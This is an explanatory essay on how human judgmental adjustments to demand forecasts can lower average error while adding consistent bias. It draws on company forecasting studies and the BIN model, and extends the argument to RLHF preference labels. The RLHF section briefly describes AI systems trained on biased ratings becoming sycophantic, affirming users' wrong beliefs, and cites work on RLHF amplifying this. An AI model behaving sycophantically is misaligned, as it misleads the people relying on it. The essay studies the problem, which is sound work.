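# When human evaluators reduce average error but add a consistent bias

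## How a judge can be more accurate and more biased at once

Companies planning production usually start with a computer's estimate of demand, called the baseline forecast, and then let people change it. Forecasters call the change a judgmental adjustment. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes this combination as the most common way for supply-chain companies to forecast demand. For example, a sales manager might raise many of next month's baseline forecasts because she knows about promotions and new customers that past sales cannot reflect. Her forecasts could be closer to actual sales than the computer's more often than not, yet still be too high most of the time.

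Human ratings of AI answers may have a similar problem. Companies that build AI systems pay raters to compare the systems' answers, then train the systems on those comparisons. Raters know things about a useful answer that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. But as a group, they may also favor answers that are longer or more agreeable than they should be. If they do, the training data could have a low average error and still be consistently biased, and a developer who checked only the average error would miss the bias.

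### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An error here is the forecast minus the outcome. If the manager forecasts 108 cases of soup and customers buy 100, her error is +8. Her bias is her average error over many forecasts, which is positive if she tends to forecast too high and negative if she tends to forecast too low. A forecaster can have zero bias and still be inaccurate, for example by missing by +30 and −30 in alternate months.

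Variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their average. It is calculated by subtracting the bias from each error, squaring the results, and averaging them. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in cases of soup rather than squared cases. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors without the bias subtracted. Because the errors are squared, one miss of 20 counts as much as four misses of 10.

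An exact identity connects the three quantities:

MSE = bias² + variance

Each error can be written as the bias, which is the average error, plus a remainder. Its square is then bias² + 2 × bias × remainder + remainder². The remainders average to zero, so the middle term drops out of the mean. The mean of the squared remainders is the variance, so the mean squared error is bias² plus the variance. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or aren't independent of one another.

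The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation is "completely trivial, yet when you think about it it's extremely important". Kahneman writes the second term as noise squared. The equation matters to the manager because a point of squared bias adds exactly as much to mean squared error as a point of variance. She can therefore lower the total by accepting some squared bias if she removes more variance.

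Suppose the computer's forecasts have a bias of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 cases. After the manager's adjustments, the bias is +4 and the standard deviation is 6.

| | Baseline forecast | After the manager's adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | +4 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 6 |
| MSE | 0 + 100 = 100 | 16 + 36 = 52 |
| Share of forecasts too high, if errors follow a bell curve | 50% | about 75% |
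| Typical miss on the total of 100 products, if errors are independent | 100 cases | about 400 cases |

The manager has nearly halved the mean squared error (MSE) but introduced a bias that the computer did not have. Her errors are less scattered because she knows about promotions and can anticipate jumps in sales that the baseline misses. Her habit of overshooting slightly accounts for the +4 bias. Because MSE squares the bias, a small bias adds little to it. With a standard deviation of 6, her bias could grow to 8 before her MSE reached the computer's 100.

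A planner should prefer the manager's forecast for any one product, but her bias matters when forecasts are added up, as the last row of the table shows. Across a hundred products, the computer's errors mostly cancel, leaving a total that is typically off by about 100 cases. The manager's scatter also mostly cancels, leaving about 60 cases, but her four extra cases per product add up to 400, making her total about four times worse than the computer's. The bias also costs companies money when they restock their warehouses, because, as Fildes and colleagues point out, the procedures they use assume an unbiased forecast.

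A second opinion wouldn't help either if the second manager had the same habit. Averaging is the usual remedy for noise, which is scatter with no consistent direction. If 25 managers each have the same +4 bias and independent scatter with a standard deviation of 6, and all the scatter comes from the managers rather than the market, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance from 36 to 1.44. The squared bias stays at 16 however many managers are added. Subtracting 4 from every forecast would remove the bias, but someone would have to know about the 4 first.

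A single forecast can't supply that knowledge. An error of +8 on soup in March may come from the manager's habit or from a wet weekend. Kahneman says that noise shows up only in a collection of judgments, but that an observer can recognise bias in one decision. He says this because he also uses "bias" for a psychological mechanism, such as prejudice against a job candidate. Bias in the sense of an average error, like noise, shows up only in a collection of judgments.

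### The pattern in real forecasts

The table uses invented numbers, but researchers have measured the pattern in company records, beginning with Mathews and Diamantopoulos (1986). Their paper, *Managerial intervention in forecasting*, found smaller errors and "some indication" of more bias after managers revised the forecasts for 281 products. Fildes and colleagues later collected forecasts and outcomes from three manufacturers and a retailer. At the manufacturers, planners raised 4,013 forecasts. The median absolute error on these fell from 20.2% to 17.6% of actual sales, but the median signed error went from 9.8% too low to 9.4% too high. The planners were right that the baseline was too low for these products, but they raised it roughly twice as far as they should have. About two-thirds of the raised forecasts were above the outcome.

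This result differs from the manager in the table in two ways. First, the planners chose which forecasts to raise, so the baseline for this group was already skewed, and the adjustments reversed the direction of the skew without changing its size much. Second, the adjustments reduced only the median error. The mean absolute error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%, which can happen when most adjustments help a little and a minority miss by a lot. Whether the adjustments seem worthwhile therefore depends on which measure is used.

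In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved bias and accuracy for only just over half of the products. People who correct a forecast can therefore make it more accurate but more biased, and in other cases they improve both or make both worse.

### How human feedback trains an AI system

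The AI counterpart of the adjusted forecast is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and then take three steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains these steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early and influential example built at OpenAI.

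1. **Preference labels.** A rater reads a prompt with two or more responses and records which response is better. Each recorded choice between two responses is a preference label. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test, and the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** Developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. It reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible.
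3. **Optimisation.** The AI system writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the system towards responses with high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from where it started.

The second step needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a rater picks one response over another equal the difference between the two responses' scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. The rater picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two.

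This rule depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as Lambert notes. A rater who was equally generous to all responses, as the manager is with the +4 in all her forecasts, would therefore not affect the labels. A bias can affect preference labels only if it is tied to a trait that one response has more of than the other. Length is an obvious candidate, as is agreement with the user, which at its worst becomes sycophancy, the habit of affirming a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Lambert lists wordiness and sycophancy among the known hazards of collecting preference data.

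The third step uses no human raters. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model in place of the contractors. The reward model therefore applies both the knowledge and the bias it learned from the labels to responses that no rater has seen. How strongly these affect the system depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Developers can also apply pressure without further training, by having the system write several responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

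InstructGPT offers some evidence for the favourable half of the manager's story. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built from. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a test of common misconceptions. Some of the improvement came from example answers that contractors wrote for an earlier stage of training. The InstructGPT paper also acknowledges that the procedure fits the system to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly OpenAI's contractors and researchers. Other contractors who had produced no training data liked the results about as much. This suggests that the results don't just reflect quirks of the original 40 contractors, but it is little evidence about any leaning that both groups shared.

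Human comparisons now make up a smaller part of training than they did in 2022. Developers can reward correctness directly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. They also use AI models as judges. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as an advantage worth guarding. These data matter most for tone, helpfulness and judgment, where no automatic check exists and a bias would be hardest to notice.

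### From the forecast to the training signal

The arithmetic of averaging gives reason to think raters could affect a training signal the way the manager affects the forecast. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. Suppose that a fifth of all labels come from raters under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. The pooled labels then favour that kind of response by 3 points more than they should. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would help average out independent errors that have no common direction, but the 3-point bias would remain.

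Those percentages are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer their account as a hypothesis and say that the size of the effect in real systems has yet to be measured. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) go further on the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proving that under certain conditions a bias in the labels passes into the reward model and grows during optimisation. Their proof shows what would follow from a biased set of labels, but developers still have to measure whether a given set is biased.

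Bias is harder to measure in ratings than in warehouse forecasts. The warehouse manager gets a sales figure at the end of every month, and anyone can subtract it from her forecast. A rater who prefers one piece of advice about a difficult colleague to another will never get such a figure. Bias in ratings is the average of judgment minus true value, so somebody has to decide what the true value is before anyone can calculate the bias. For this reason, the forecasting evidence doesn't automatically apply to ratings. It shows that people can improve a set of judgments and skew it at the same time, but it is still a hypothesis that raters do this to AI training data, which a developer can test.

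A developer who mistakes a shared skew for noise will buy more labels and keep the skew, so the first step is to separate the two. The second is to check whether raters have reasons to lean one way, as sales managers and stock analysts often do, because the comparison holds only to the extent that they do. The developer then has to estimate how training would affect a skew of a given size, since one that looks negligible in the labels may not stay negligible under optimisation pressure. The fourth step is to test the data, for instance on mixed pairs, where only one of the two responses has the suspect trait. Correction comes last, and it has to preserve what the raters know. Discarding the manager's adjustments would remove the skew but raise the MSE from 52 back to 100, while subtracting her 4-case bias would lower it to 36.

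## Splitting error into bias, noise and missing information

Once outcomes are known, a company can measure a judge's bias directly. For each case, it needs the computer's baseline forecast, the judge's adjusted forecast and the outcome. The company should calculate the bias and variance of both sets of forecasts, since the computer's may also be biased.

The average error is an estimate of the bias. If the errors are independent, the typical distance between this estimate and the true bias is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. The sales manager's errors have a standard deviation of 6 cases of soup, so this distance is 2 cases after nine forecasts and 1 after 36. An average error of +4 cases would suggest a bias after nine forecasts and would be hard to attribute to chance after 36.

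### Averaging many cases

The manager has the lower MSE for a single product, 52 against 100, but the computer does better on the total for a hundred products. To find how many products it takes for the computer to do better, suppose a planner wants the average demand across n products, and the errors are independent. Averaging divides the variance by n but does not change the bias, so the computer's MSE becomes 100/n and the manager's becomes 16 + 36/n.

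| Products in the average | Computer's MSE | Manager's MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 4 | 17.44 |
| 100 | 1 | 16.36 |

The two are equally accurate when averaging four products. Beyond that, the manager's average is less accurate, even though she is the better judge of a single product. The break-even number of products is the variance she removes divided by the square of the bias she adds, here 64/16. If her bias were 1 case instead of 4, the break-even number would be 64, and with a bias of half a case it would be 256. Even a small bias therefore makes her average less accurate once the pool is large enough.

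This depends on the computer's errors cancelling out across products. If a wet summer reduces sales of every product, and the manager anticipates this but the computer's forecasts don't account for it, her forecasts may remain more accurate however many products the planner averages.

The crossing also matters when a model learns from many labels, because training tends to average out random errors and keep consistent ones. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates training a forecasting model on either prediction-market estimates, which have low variance but high bias, or final outcomes, which have high variance but low bias. As the bias in the market estimates grows, fewer examples are needed before training on outcomes works better.

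If the manager's bias is constant and the planner knows it, the planner can subtract 4 from every forecast. The MSE is then 36/n, which is below the computer's 100/n for any n, so there is no crossing. In practice, the planner has to estimate the bias from m past outcomes, and any error in that estimate shifts every corrected forecast by the same amount. The MSE of the corrected average is then 36/n + 36/m. For a single product, three past outcomes are enough for the correction to lower the MSE. For an average of 100 products, the planner needs at least 57 past outcomes before the corrected forecasts beat the computer's.

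The bias may also change. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) warns that when conditions change, correcting for a bias that no longer exists can make forecasts worse.

### Mean bias and regression bias

A constant +4 is the simplest kind of bias. The econometrician Henri Theil called this mean bias and separated it from regression bias, in which errors vary systematically with the size of the forecast. Suppose a second manager overreacts to what he hears. He forecasts 150 cases for products that sell 140 on average, and 50 for products that sell 60. If he makes both forecasts equally often, his average error is zero, but anyone who knows his habit can predict whether his next forecast will be too high or too low.

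A regression can detect both kinds of bias. The analyst subtracts the forecast from the outcome and fits a straight line to the result:

outcome − forecast = α + β × forecast + residual

Unbiased forecasts have α = 0 and β = 0. For the first manager, β is 0 and α is −4, which is negative because this subtraction reverses the order used for the errors above. For the second manager, α is 20 and β is −0.2, which gives −10 at a forecast of 150 and +10 at a forecast of 50. His α is far from zero even though his mean bias is zero, so the analyst has to test the two coefficients together.

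Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out an equivalent test. They regressed the outcome itself on the forecast, where an unbiased forecaster has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. They also used the slope, b, to split the MSE into three parts:

MSE = bias² + (1 − b)² × variance of the forecasts + residual variance

The second manager's slope is 0.8 and his forecasts have a variance of 2,500, so regression bias adds 0.04 × 2,500 = 100 to his MSE, which equals the computer's entire MSE. The fitted line also gives the correction, which is to multiply his forecast by 0.8 and add 20.

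Real forecasts can have the same problem. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined predictions of annual US gross national product for 1953 to 1963. One set averaged $447.3 billion against an actual average of $458.1 billion, and mean bias made up 39% of its MSE. Another set averaged $459.9 billion, only $1.8 billion too high, and mean bias made up 5% of its MSE, but regression bias made up 55%. Someone who checked only the average error would have missed this regression bias. Each set covers only 11 years, so the percentages are rough. Franses (2010), in *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts*, used the regression test and found bias in 11 of 21 sets of regional revenue forecasts at the airline KLM, although their average errors were close to zero.

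A straight-line test for bias can miss a more complicated pattern, and *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* describes the biases in adjusted forecasts as generally nonlinear. The analyst should also sort cases by forecast rather than by outcome. Even an ideal forecaster will have been too low on the products that sold best, because some of those sales were due to luck.

Random scatter can also produce a slope below 1, even when a forecaster has no habit of exaggerating. Suppose the predictable part of demand varies across products with a standard deviation of 50, and a third manager estimates it correctly except for random scatter with a standard deviation of 25. The slope is then 2,500/(2,500 + 625), which is again 0.8. Her highest forecasts are too high on average because forecasts with upward scatter are more likely to be among the highest. To tell the two explanations apart, the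 company can ask several people to forecast the same products independently and average their answers. Averaging reduces random scatter and moves the slope towards 1, but it doesn't remove a shared habit of exaggerating.

### Noise and missing information

The variance in the MSE can come from noise, when the judge's answers vary for no good reason, or from missing information, when the judge lacks relevant facts. Suppose the computer's variance of 100 comes entirely from missing information, such as promotions it has no record of. The first manager's knowledge might remove 80 of that, while her own inconsistency adds 16. Her variance is then 20 + 16 = 36, as before. She is noisier than the computer but still more accurate, because she has information it lacks. Averaging her forecast with those of equally well-informed colleagues would reduce the 16 from noise but not the 20 from missing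 information.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposed a statistical model, BIN, that estimates the three components from probability forecasts. The paper illustrates the model with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is in fact 0.25. The table adds each forecaster's Brier score, which is the MSE of a probability forecast with the event coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

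| Forecaster | Predictions | Average prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | Always 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and thinks it counts | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Sees nothing and thinks heads has a 60% chance | Always 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.200 |
| Sees the first toss and thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.130 |

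The second and third forecasters' predictions vary equally, but only the second's vary with the outcome. That variation is information, while the third's is noise. The last forecaster is biased but much more accurate than the unbiased forecaster who sees nothing, because seeing one real toss reduces error more than the mistaken belief increases it.

With real events, nobody can list the facts that a forecaster used. The BIN model therefore treats each event as the result of a hidden total of all relevant signals, and the event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has a personal reading of that total. The model assumes that the total and the readings follow bell curves, and it scales the total to have a variance of 1. It then defines the components as follows:

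- **Bias** is the average reading minus the average total.
- **Information** is the covariance between the reading and the total, from 0 for no knowledge to 1 for complete knowledge.
- **Noise** is the variance of the reading minus that covariance.

The model also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for them, and a noisy forecaster who had made her predictions less extreme would look the same as a less informed one with no noise.

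Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015. They compared predictions made 30 days before each question closed, using 87 to 191 questions per comparison. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability and some to teams. It also put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of the comparison group's Brier score that each change removed.

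| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, individuals | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
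| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction contributed most in every comparison. This was true even of the tutorial, which was meant to reduce biases such as neglecting base rates. Among individuals, training lowered the noise estimate from 0.91 to 0.70 but the bias estimate only from 0.46 to 0.45. The positive bias estimates mean that forecasters overestimated the chance that the status quo would change.

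Assigning percentages requires choosing how to divide the credit, because the effect of each improvement depends on which others have already been made. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a forecaster with no information who says 0 or 1 at random and has a Brier score of 0.5. Giving her perfect information first doesn't improve her score, because the noise overwhelms it, and removing the noise then lowers the score by the full 0.5. In the opposite order, each step lowers it by 0.25. The model averages over all possible orders, which attributes 0.375 to noise reduction and 0.125 to information.

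The tournament compared people with other people, so these results don't show that a person who corrects a computer does so mainly by being less noisy. Untrained people's forecasts contain a lot of noise that can be removed. A program that returns the same forecast whenever it gets the same data has less, although it can still react to random movements in past sales. A person's advantage over it is more likely to be information. BIN estimates for AI forecasters show that error can also fall mainly through better information. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained with different scoring rules against the same untrained model. The model trained on the Brier score improved mostly through information, with little contribution from reduced noise. Two others became noisier, which offset their gains from information and lower bias.

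Noise in the BIN model also includes more than scatter that averages away. It includes overconfidence, which Theil's method would count as regression bias, and forecasters can share noise, for example by all reacting to the same irrelevant news story. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that noise might also absorb systematic effects that their model leaves out. A contributor to the discussion of Commoncog's *Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases* objected that the three components are statistical constructs, which the researchers inferred from old tournament data and did not test on new data. However, Satopää and colleagues ran a small laboratory check in which people predicted the moves of programmed players in a repeated game. When the researchers changed the amount of information, noise or bias in what people saw, the model's estimates reflected the changes.

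A follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), applied the model to methods of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. It can even waste information. If one forecaster disagrees with the rest because she knows something they don't, averaging treats her knowledge as noise.

### Error measures that hide or exaggerate bias

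Mean squared error (MSE) splits into squared bias and variance, but this identity holds only for squared errors. Companies often use absolute or percentage errors instead, and these can rank a biased forecast above an unbiased one. Suppose a product sells 80 cases in each of four months and 180 in a fifth month with a promotion. One forecaster predicts the average, 100, every month, and another predicts 80. The forecast of 80 is too low by 20 cases on average, yet its mean absolute error is 20 cases, compared with 32 for the unbiased forecast.

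| Measure | Always 100 | Always 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (average error) | 0 | −20 |
| Mean squared error | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Mean absolute error | 32 | 20 |
| Mean signed percentage error | +11% | −11% |
| Median signed percentage error | +25% | 0% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25% | 0% |

The unbiased forecast scores better only in the first two rows. Mean absolute error is lowest when a forecaster predicts the median outcome, which is below the mean when a few months have very high sales. The median percentage errors are unaffected by the promotion, so the biased forecast looks perfect and the unbiased one appears to have a bias of 25%. The mean percentage error divides each miss by that month's sales, so a miss of 20 counts for more in a quiet month, and the unbiased forecast appears to be 11% too high.

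The apparent bias of the planners' raised forecasts at the three manufacturers also depends on whether the mean or the median is used. Fildes and colleagues found that these forecasts were 29.6% too high by the mean signed percentage error, about three times the median figure.

Measures of ranking can miss a consistent bias entirely. AUC, a common one, is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to an event that happened than to one that did not. Adding 0.1 to every prediction doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change AUC. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that AUC stayed fairly stable when a model was trained on deliberately corrupted human forecasts, because systematic bias preserved the order of the predictions.

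An analyst looking for bias should report the average signed error in the original units alongside the mean squared error. To compare products of very different sizes, the analyst can divide errors by a fixed figure for each product instead of by each month's sales. Fildes and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of each product's sales in their regression test.

### When noise offsets bias

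Poodiack Parsons, Torenvlied and Bodini (2025) argue in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* that noise can sometimes help by weakening the influence of biased advice, whereas in everything so far it has only added to error. They simulated four decision-makers, similar to police officers on patrol, who encounter 1,000 people and decide whether to detain each one. An officer starts with a belief between 0 and 1 that the person is guilty, receives advice, and detains the person if the updated belief is at least 0.5.

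To simulate advice, the model first raises the belief to a power that represents the advisor's bias. A power of 1 is neutral and a power below 1 favours detention. For example, a power of 0.5 turns a belief of 0.3 into 0.55, enough to detain. If the advisor is a human rather than an algorithm, the model then adds a random shock of up to 0.25 or 0.5 in either direction. Poodiack Parsons and colleagues ran each combination of bias and noise 50 times and found that noise moved the number of detentions towards the number under neutral advice, especially when the bias was strong.

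In the formula, if starting beliefs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, neutral advice leads to detention in 50% of encounters. Advice with a power of 0.25 raises this to 94% without noise, but only to 80% with evenly spread shocks of up to 0.5. The shocks average zero, yet they change the result because the decision has a cut-off. When most beliefs are already above 0.5, random shocks push more of them below the cut-off than they push others above it. An average of numerical forecasts has no cut-off, so random errors do not change its bias. But a preference label is a choice between two options, so random mistakes by raters would pull their choices towards 50–50, weakening both a skew and the useful signal about quality.

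The simulation can't show that noise makes decisions better. An officer's starting belief is unrelated to whether the person is guilty, and the advice adds no information about guilt. Noise therefore changes how many people officers detain, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. In the main simulations, 90% of the people are guilty, so detaining almost everyone is usually correct. When officers detain 94% of people, they make the right decision in 85% of encounters. Noise lowers the detention rate to 80% and the share of right decisions to 74%, though officers also detain fewer innocent people.

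Poodiack Parsons and colleagues say their model concerns behaviour rather than the correctness of predictions, and propose experiments to test it. They note that the officers in the model never learn from experience, and that real algorithms can be noisy. The boundaries at 0 and 1 also contribute to the result, because an officer who is already certain can only become less certain.

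## Evidence from sales forecasts that managers adjust

The earliest evidence that managers can reduce error while adding bias comes from Mathews and Diamantopoulos's study of 281 products at a single company. The baseline forecasts came from a smoothing model, which projects a weighted average of past sales. The managers' revisions made the errors smaller and less variable, and improved more forecasts than they worsened.

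Three more papers by the same pair, published between 1989 and 1992, also found that managers tended to improve accuracy, sometimes only slightly, and to introduce bias. But all four studies used the same company, as Fildes and colleagues point out, so they can't show that the pattern is common. The managers' habits or the weaknesses of the smoothing model may have been unique to that company.

### Raised and lowered forecasts at four companies

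Fildes and colleagues had broader data, from a retailer and three manufacturers of drugs, food and household products. They described the data in a 2006 working paper and later in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), an article on more than 60,000 forecasts. At each company, staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to agree on the final figure. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

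The table separates the forecasts that planners raised from those they lowered. Each cell gives the figure before and after the adjustment, as a percentage of actual sales. (The working paper prints a formula in which a positive error means a forecast that was too high, but its results use the opposite sign.)

| | Median signed error | Median absolute error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
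| Manufacturers, 4,013 raised | 9.8% too low → 9.4% too high | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, 3,392 lowered | 14.0% too high → 2.2% too low | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Retailer, 3,049 raised | 0.0% → 39.2% too high | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% |
| Retailer, 2,409 lowered | 22.3% too high → 3.6% too low | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |

When planners lowered a forecast, they usually reduced both the error and the bias. The retailer's planners doubled the median error when they raised forecasts, and they added a large bias where the baseline had none. Only the manufacturers' raised forecasts gave a mixed result.

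A company's overall bias depends on its mix of raised and lowered forecasts. Weighting the manufacturers' averages by the number of forecasts (7,405 in total) gives a mean absolute error of about 37% before adjustment and 34% after. The mean signed error went from about 14% too high to 18% too high. As a group, the manufacturers' planners therefore reduced the average error but added upward bias, like the sales manager with the +4 bias, though on a smaller scale and from a baseline that was already too high. These are mean percentage errors, which may exaggerate the bias.

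The planners gained all of this accuracy by lowering forecasts. If they had lowered the same forecasts but left the others at the baseline, the mean absolute error would have been about 28% and the average forecast would have been only about 1% too low. That is easy to say in hindsight, but a planner who knows about a coming promotion can't leave the forecast at the baseline. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, call a ban on raising forecasts unrealistic for most companies.

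### Why the typical raise helped but the average raise hurt

The manufacturers' raised forecasts fall into three groups of almost equal size. In 34% of cases, planners were right to raise the forecast but didn't raise it enough, and they reduced the absolute error by an average of 16 percentage points. In 32%, they were right to raise it but went too far, which increased the error by an average of 8 points. In the remaining 34%, sales came in below the baseline, so any increase was a mistake. These raises added an average of 44 points to the error, which outweighed the gains in the first group.

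Planners chose the right direction for 74% of their larger upward adjustments but only 55% of their smaller ones. Fildes and colleagues suggest that people make small changes when their information is unreliable and large ones only when they have a good reason. But the bias tended to grow with the size of the adjustment. Planners who made large changes gave their information too much weight when deciding how far to move the forecast.

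At the manufacturers, 43% of the raises that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction, compared with 34% of all raises. This is evidence against the explanation that planners correctly expected a promotion to lift sales but raised the forecast a month too early. If that were the cause, few adjustments in the month after a mistake should also go the wrong way.

Even the improvement in the median error may not be dependable. Fildes and colleagues set aside about a fifth of the data, from the end of each company's records, to test correction methods. In this period, the forecasts that the manufacturers raised had a median absolute error of 21.7%, slightly worse than the baseline's 21.0%.

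How much credit planners deserve also depends on how good the software's forecasts were. The companies' software used methods far from best practice, and nobody had tuned them to the data. At the retailer, using the last period's sales as the forecast would have been more accurate than either the software or the planners. Where planners did improve on the software, they may partly have been correcting errors that a better program could have avoided.

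### When the forecast is really a stock level

Fildes and Goodwin investigated why a major national retailer put so much effort into adjusting its forecasts when the adjustments made them worse. They found that its forecasters were often choosing a stock level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than estimating expected demand. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, for example, they might enter 550 to avoid running out.

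Suppose demand for soup follows a bell curve with an average of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who wants only a 10% chance of running out should stock about 113 cases. An analyst who compares this figure with sales will record a bias of about +13 cases, although the forecaster has made no mistake about demand.

The retailer's practice still caused problems. Its staff called the adjusted figures forecasts, so other managers could mistake them for expected sales. The forecasters also had not worked out what chance of running out would balance the cost of extra stock against the cost of disappointing customers.

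Clear instructions may not prevent this confusion. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which researchers asked people for the most likely demand and rewarded them for small errors. Participants still took account of the service level, the target for how often stock should meet demand. Fahimnia and colleagues ran their own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. When the target was high, participants were especially prone to forecast too much demand during promotions.

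### What larger collections of forecasts show

The four companies are a small sample, however many forecasts they supplied. In 2025, Fildes and colleagues reanalyzed data from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved bias and accuracy for only just over half of the products. This weakens any general rule that people reduce error but add bias. Under such a rule, adjustments would usually improve accuracy and worsen bias, but in the pooled data planners did about equally well on both.

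Results also differed widely across the datasets. Citing an earlier version of the reanalysis, Fahimnia and colleagues give a range of 37.5% to 77.5% for improvements in bias and 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in accuracy. A manager can therefore learn little from the overall average about whether adjustments help at a particular company.

The difference between raising and lowering forecasts held up better. Planners were more likely to reduce accuracy when they raised a forecast, and they usually improved it when they lowered one, particularly by a large amount. But Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information unavailable to the software. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or of little value. This weakens the usual defence of adjustment, which is that people have information the software lacks.

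Habit may explain some of these adjustments. *Managing Sales Forecasters* (de Bruijn and Franses, 2012) summarises research on more than 30,000 forecasts at a Dutch drug company. Managers there changed about 90% of the software's baseline forecasts, and 54% of their changes were upwards. The researchers could predict about 44% of the variation in the size of the adjustments, mainly from the managers' habits. The managers' forecasts were essentially no more accurate than the software's, measured by root mean squared error.

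An average across managers can also hide opposite faults among them. De Bruijn and Franses studied 67 forecasters responsible for 2,472 products at a German drug company and identified two types. As adjustments got larger, the first type's errors grew about twice as fast as the second's. The first type also made larger errors when lowering a forecast than when raising it by the same amount, while the second type did worse when raising. When De Bruijn and Franses analyzed all the forecasters as one group, several of these effects seemed to disappear.

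### Two experiments with retail merchants

Companies adjust forecasts to make better decisions, but a more accurate forecast doesn't always raise profit. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested the effect on profit at a chain that sells spare parts. Merchants could override the forecasts that the chain fed into its inventory algorithm for some products but not for others. Allowing overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average.

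The merchants also provide a counterexample to the idea that people add bias when they reduce error. In a web appendix covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants, Kesavan and colleagues separate the effect of the overrides on bias from their effect on variance. If ε is the baseline's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is:

variance of ε + variance of η + 2 × covariance of ε and η

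The covariance between merchants' changes and the baseline's errors is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. The changes also add their own variance, so they reduce the total variance of the errors only if the covariance is below minus half the variance of the changes. The changes had a variance of 2,361, and the covariance was −2,065. The merchants therefore added 2,361 to the error variance but removed 4,130, twice the size of the covariance, for a net reduction of about 1,768. They moved the average forecast by only 0.32.

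The merchants overreacted slightly. Dividing 2,065 by 2,361 gives 0.87, so on average they would have done best by making changes 87% as large as the ones they made. The manufacturers' planners overreacted more, raising forecasts about twice as far as they should have.

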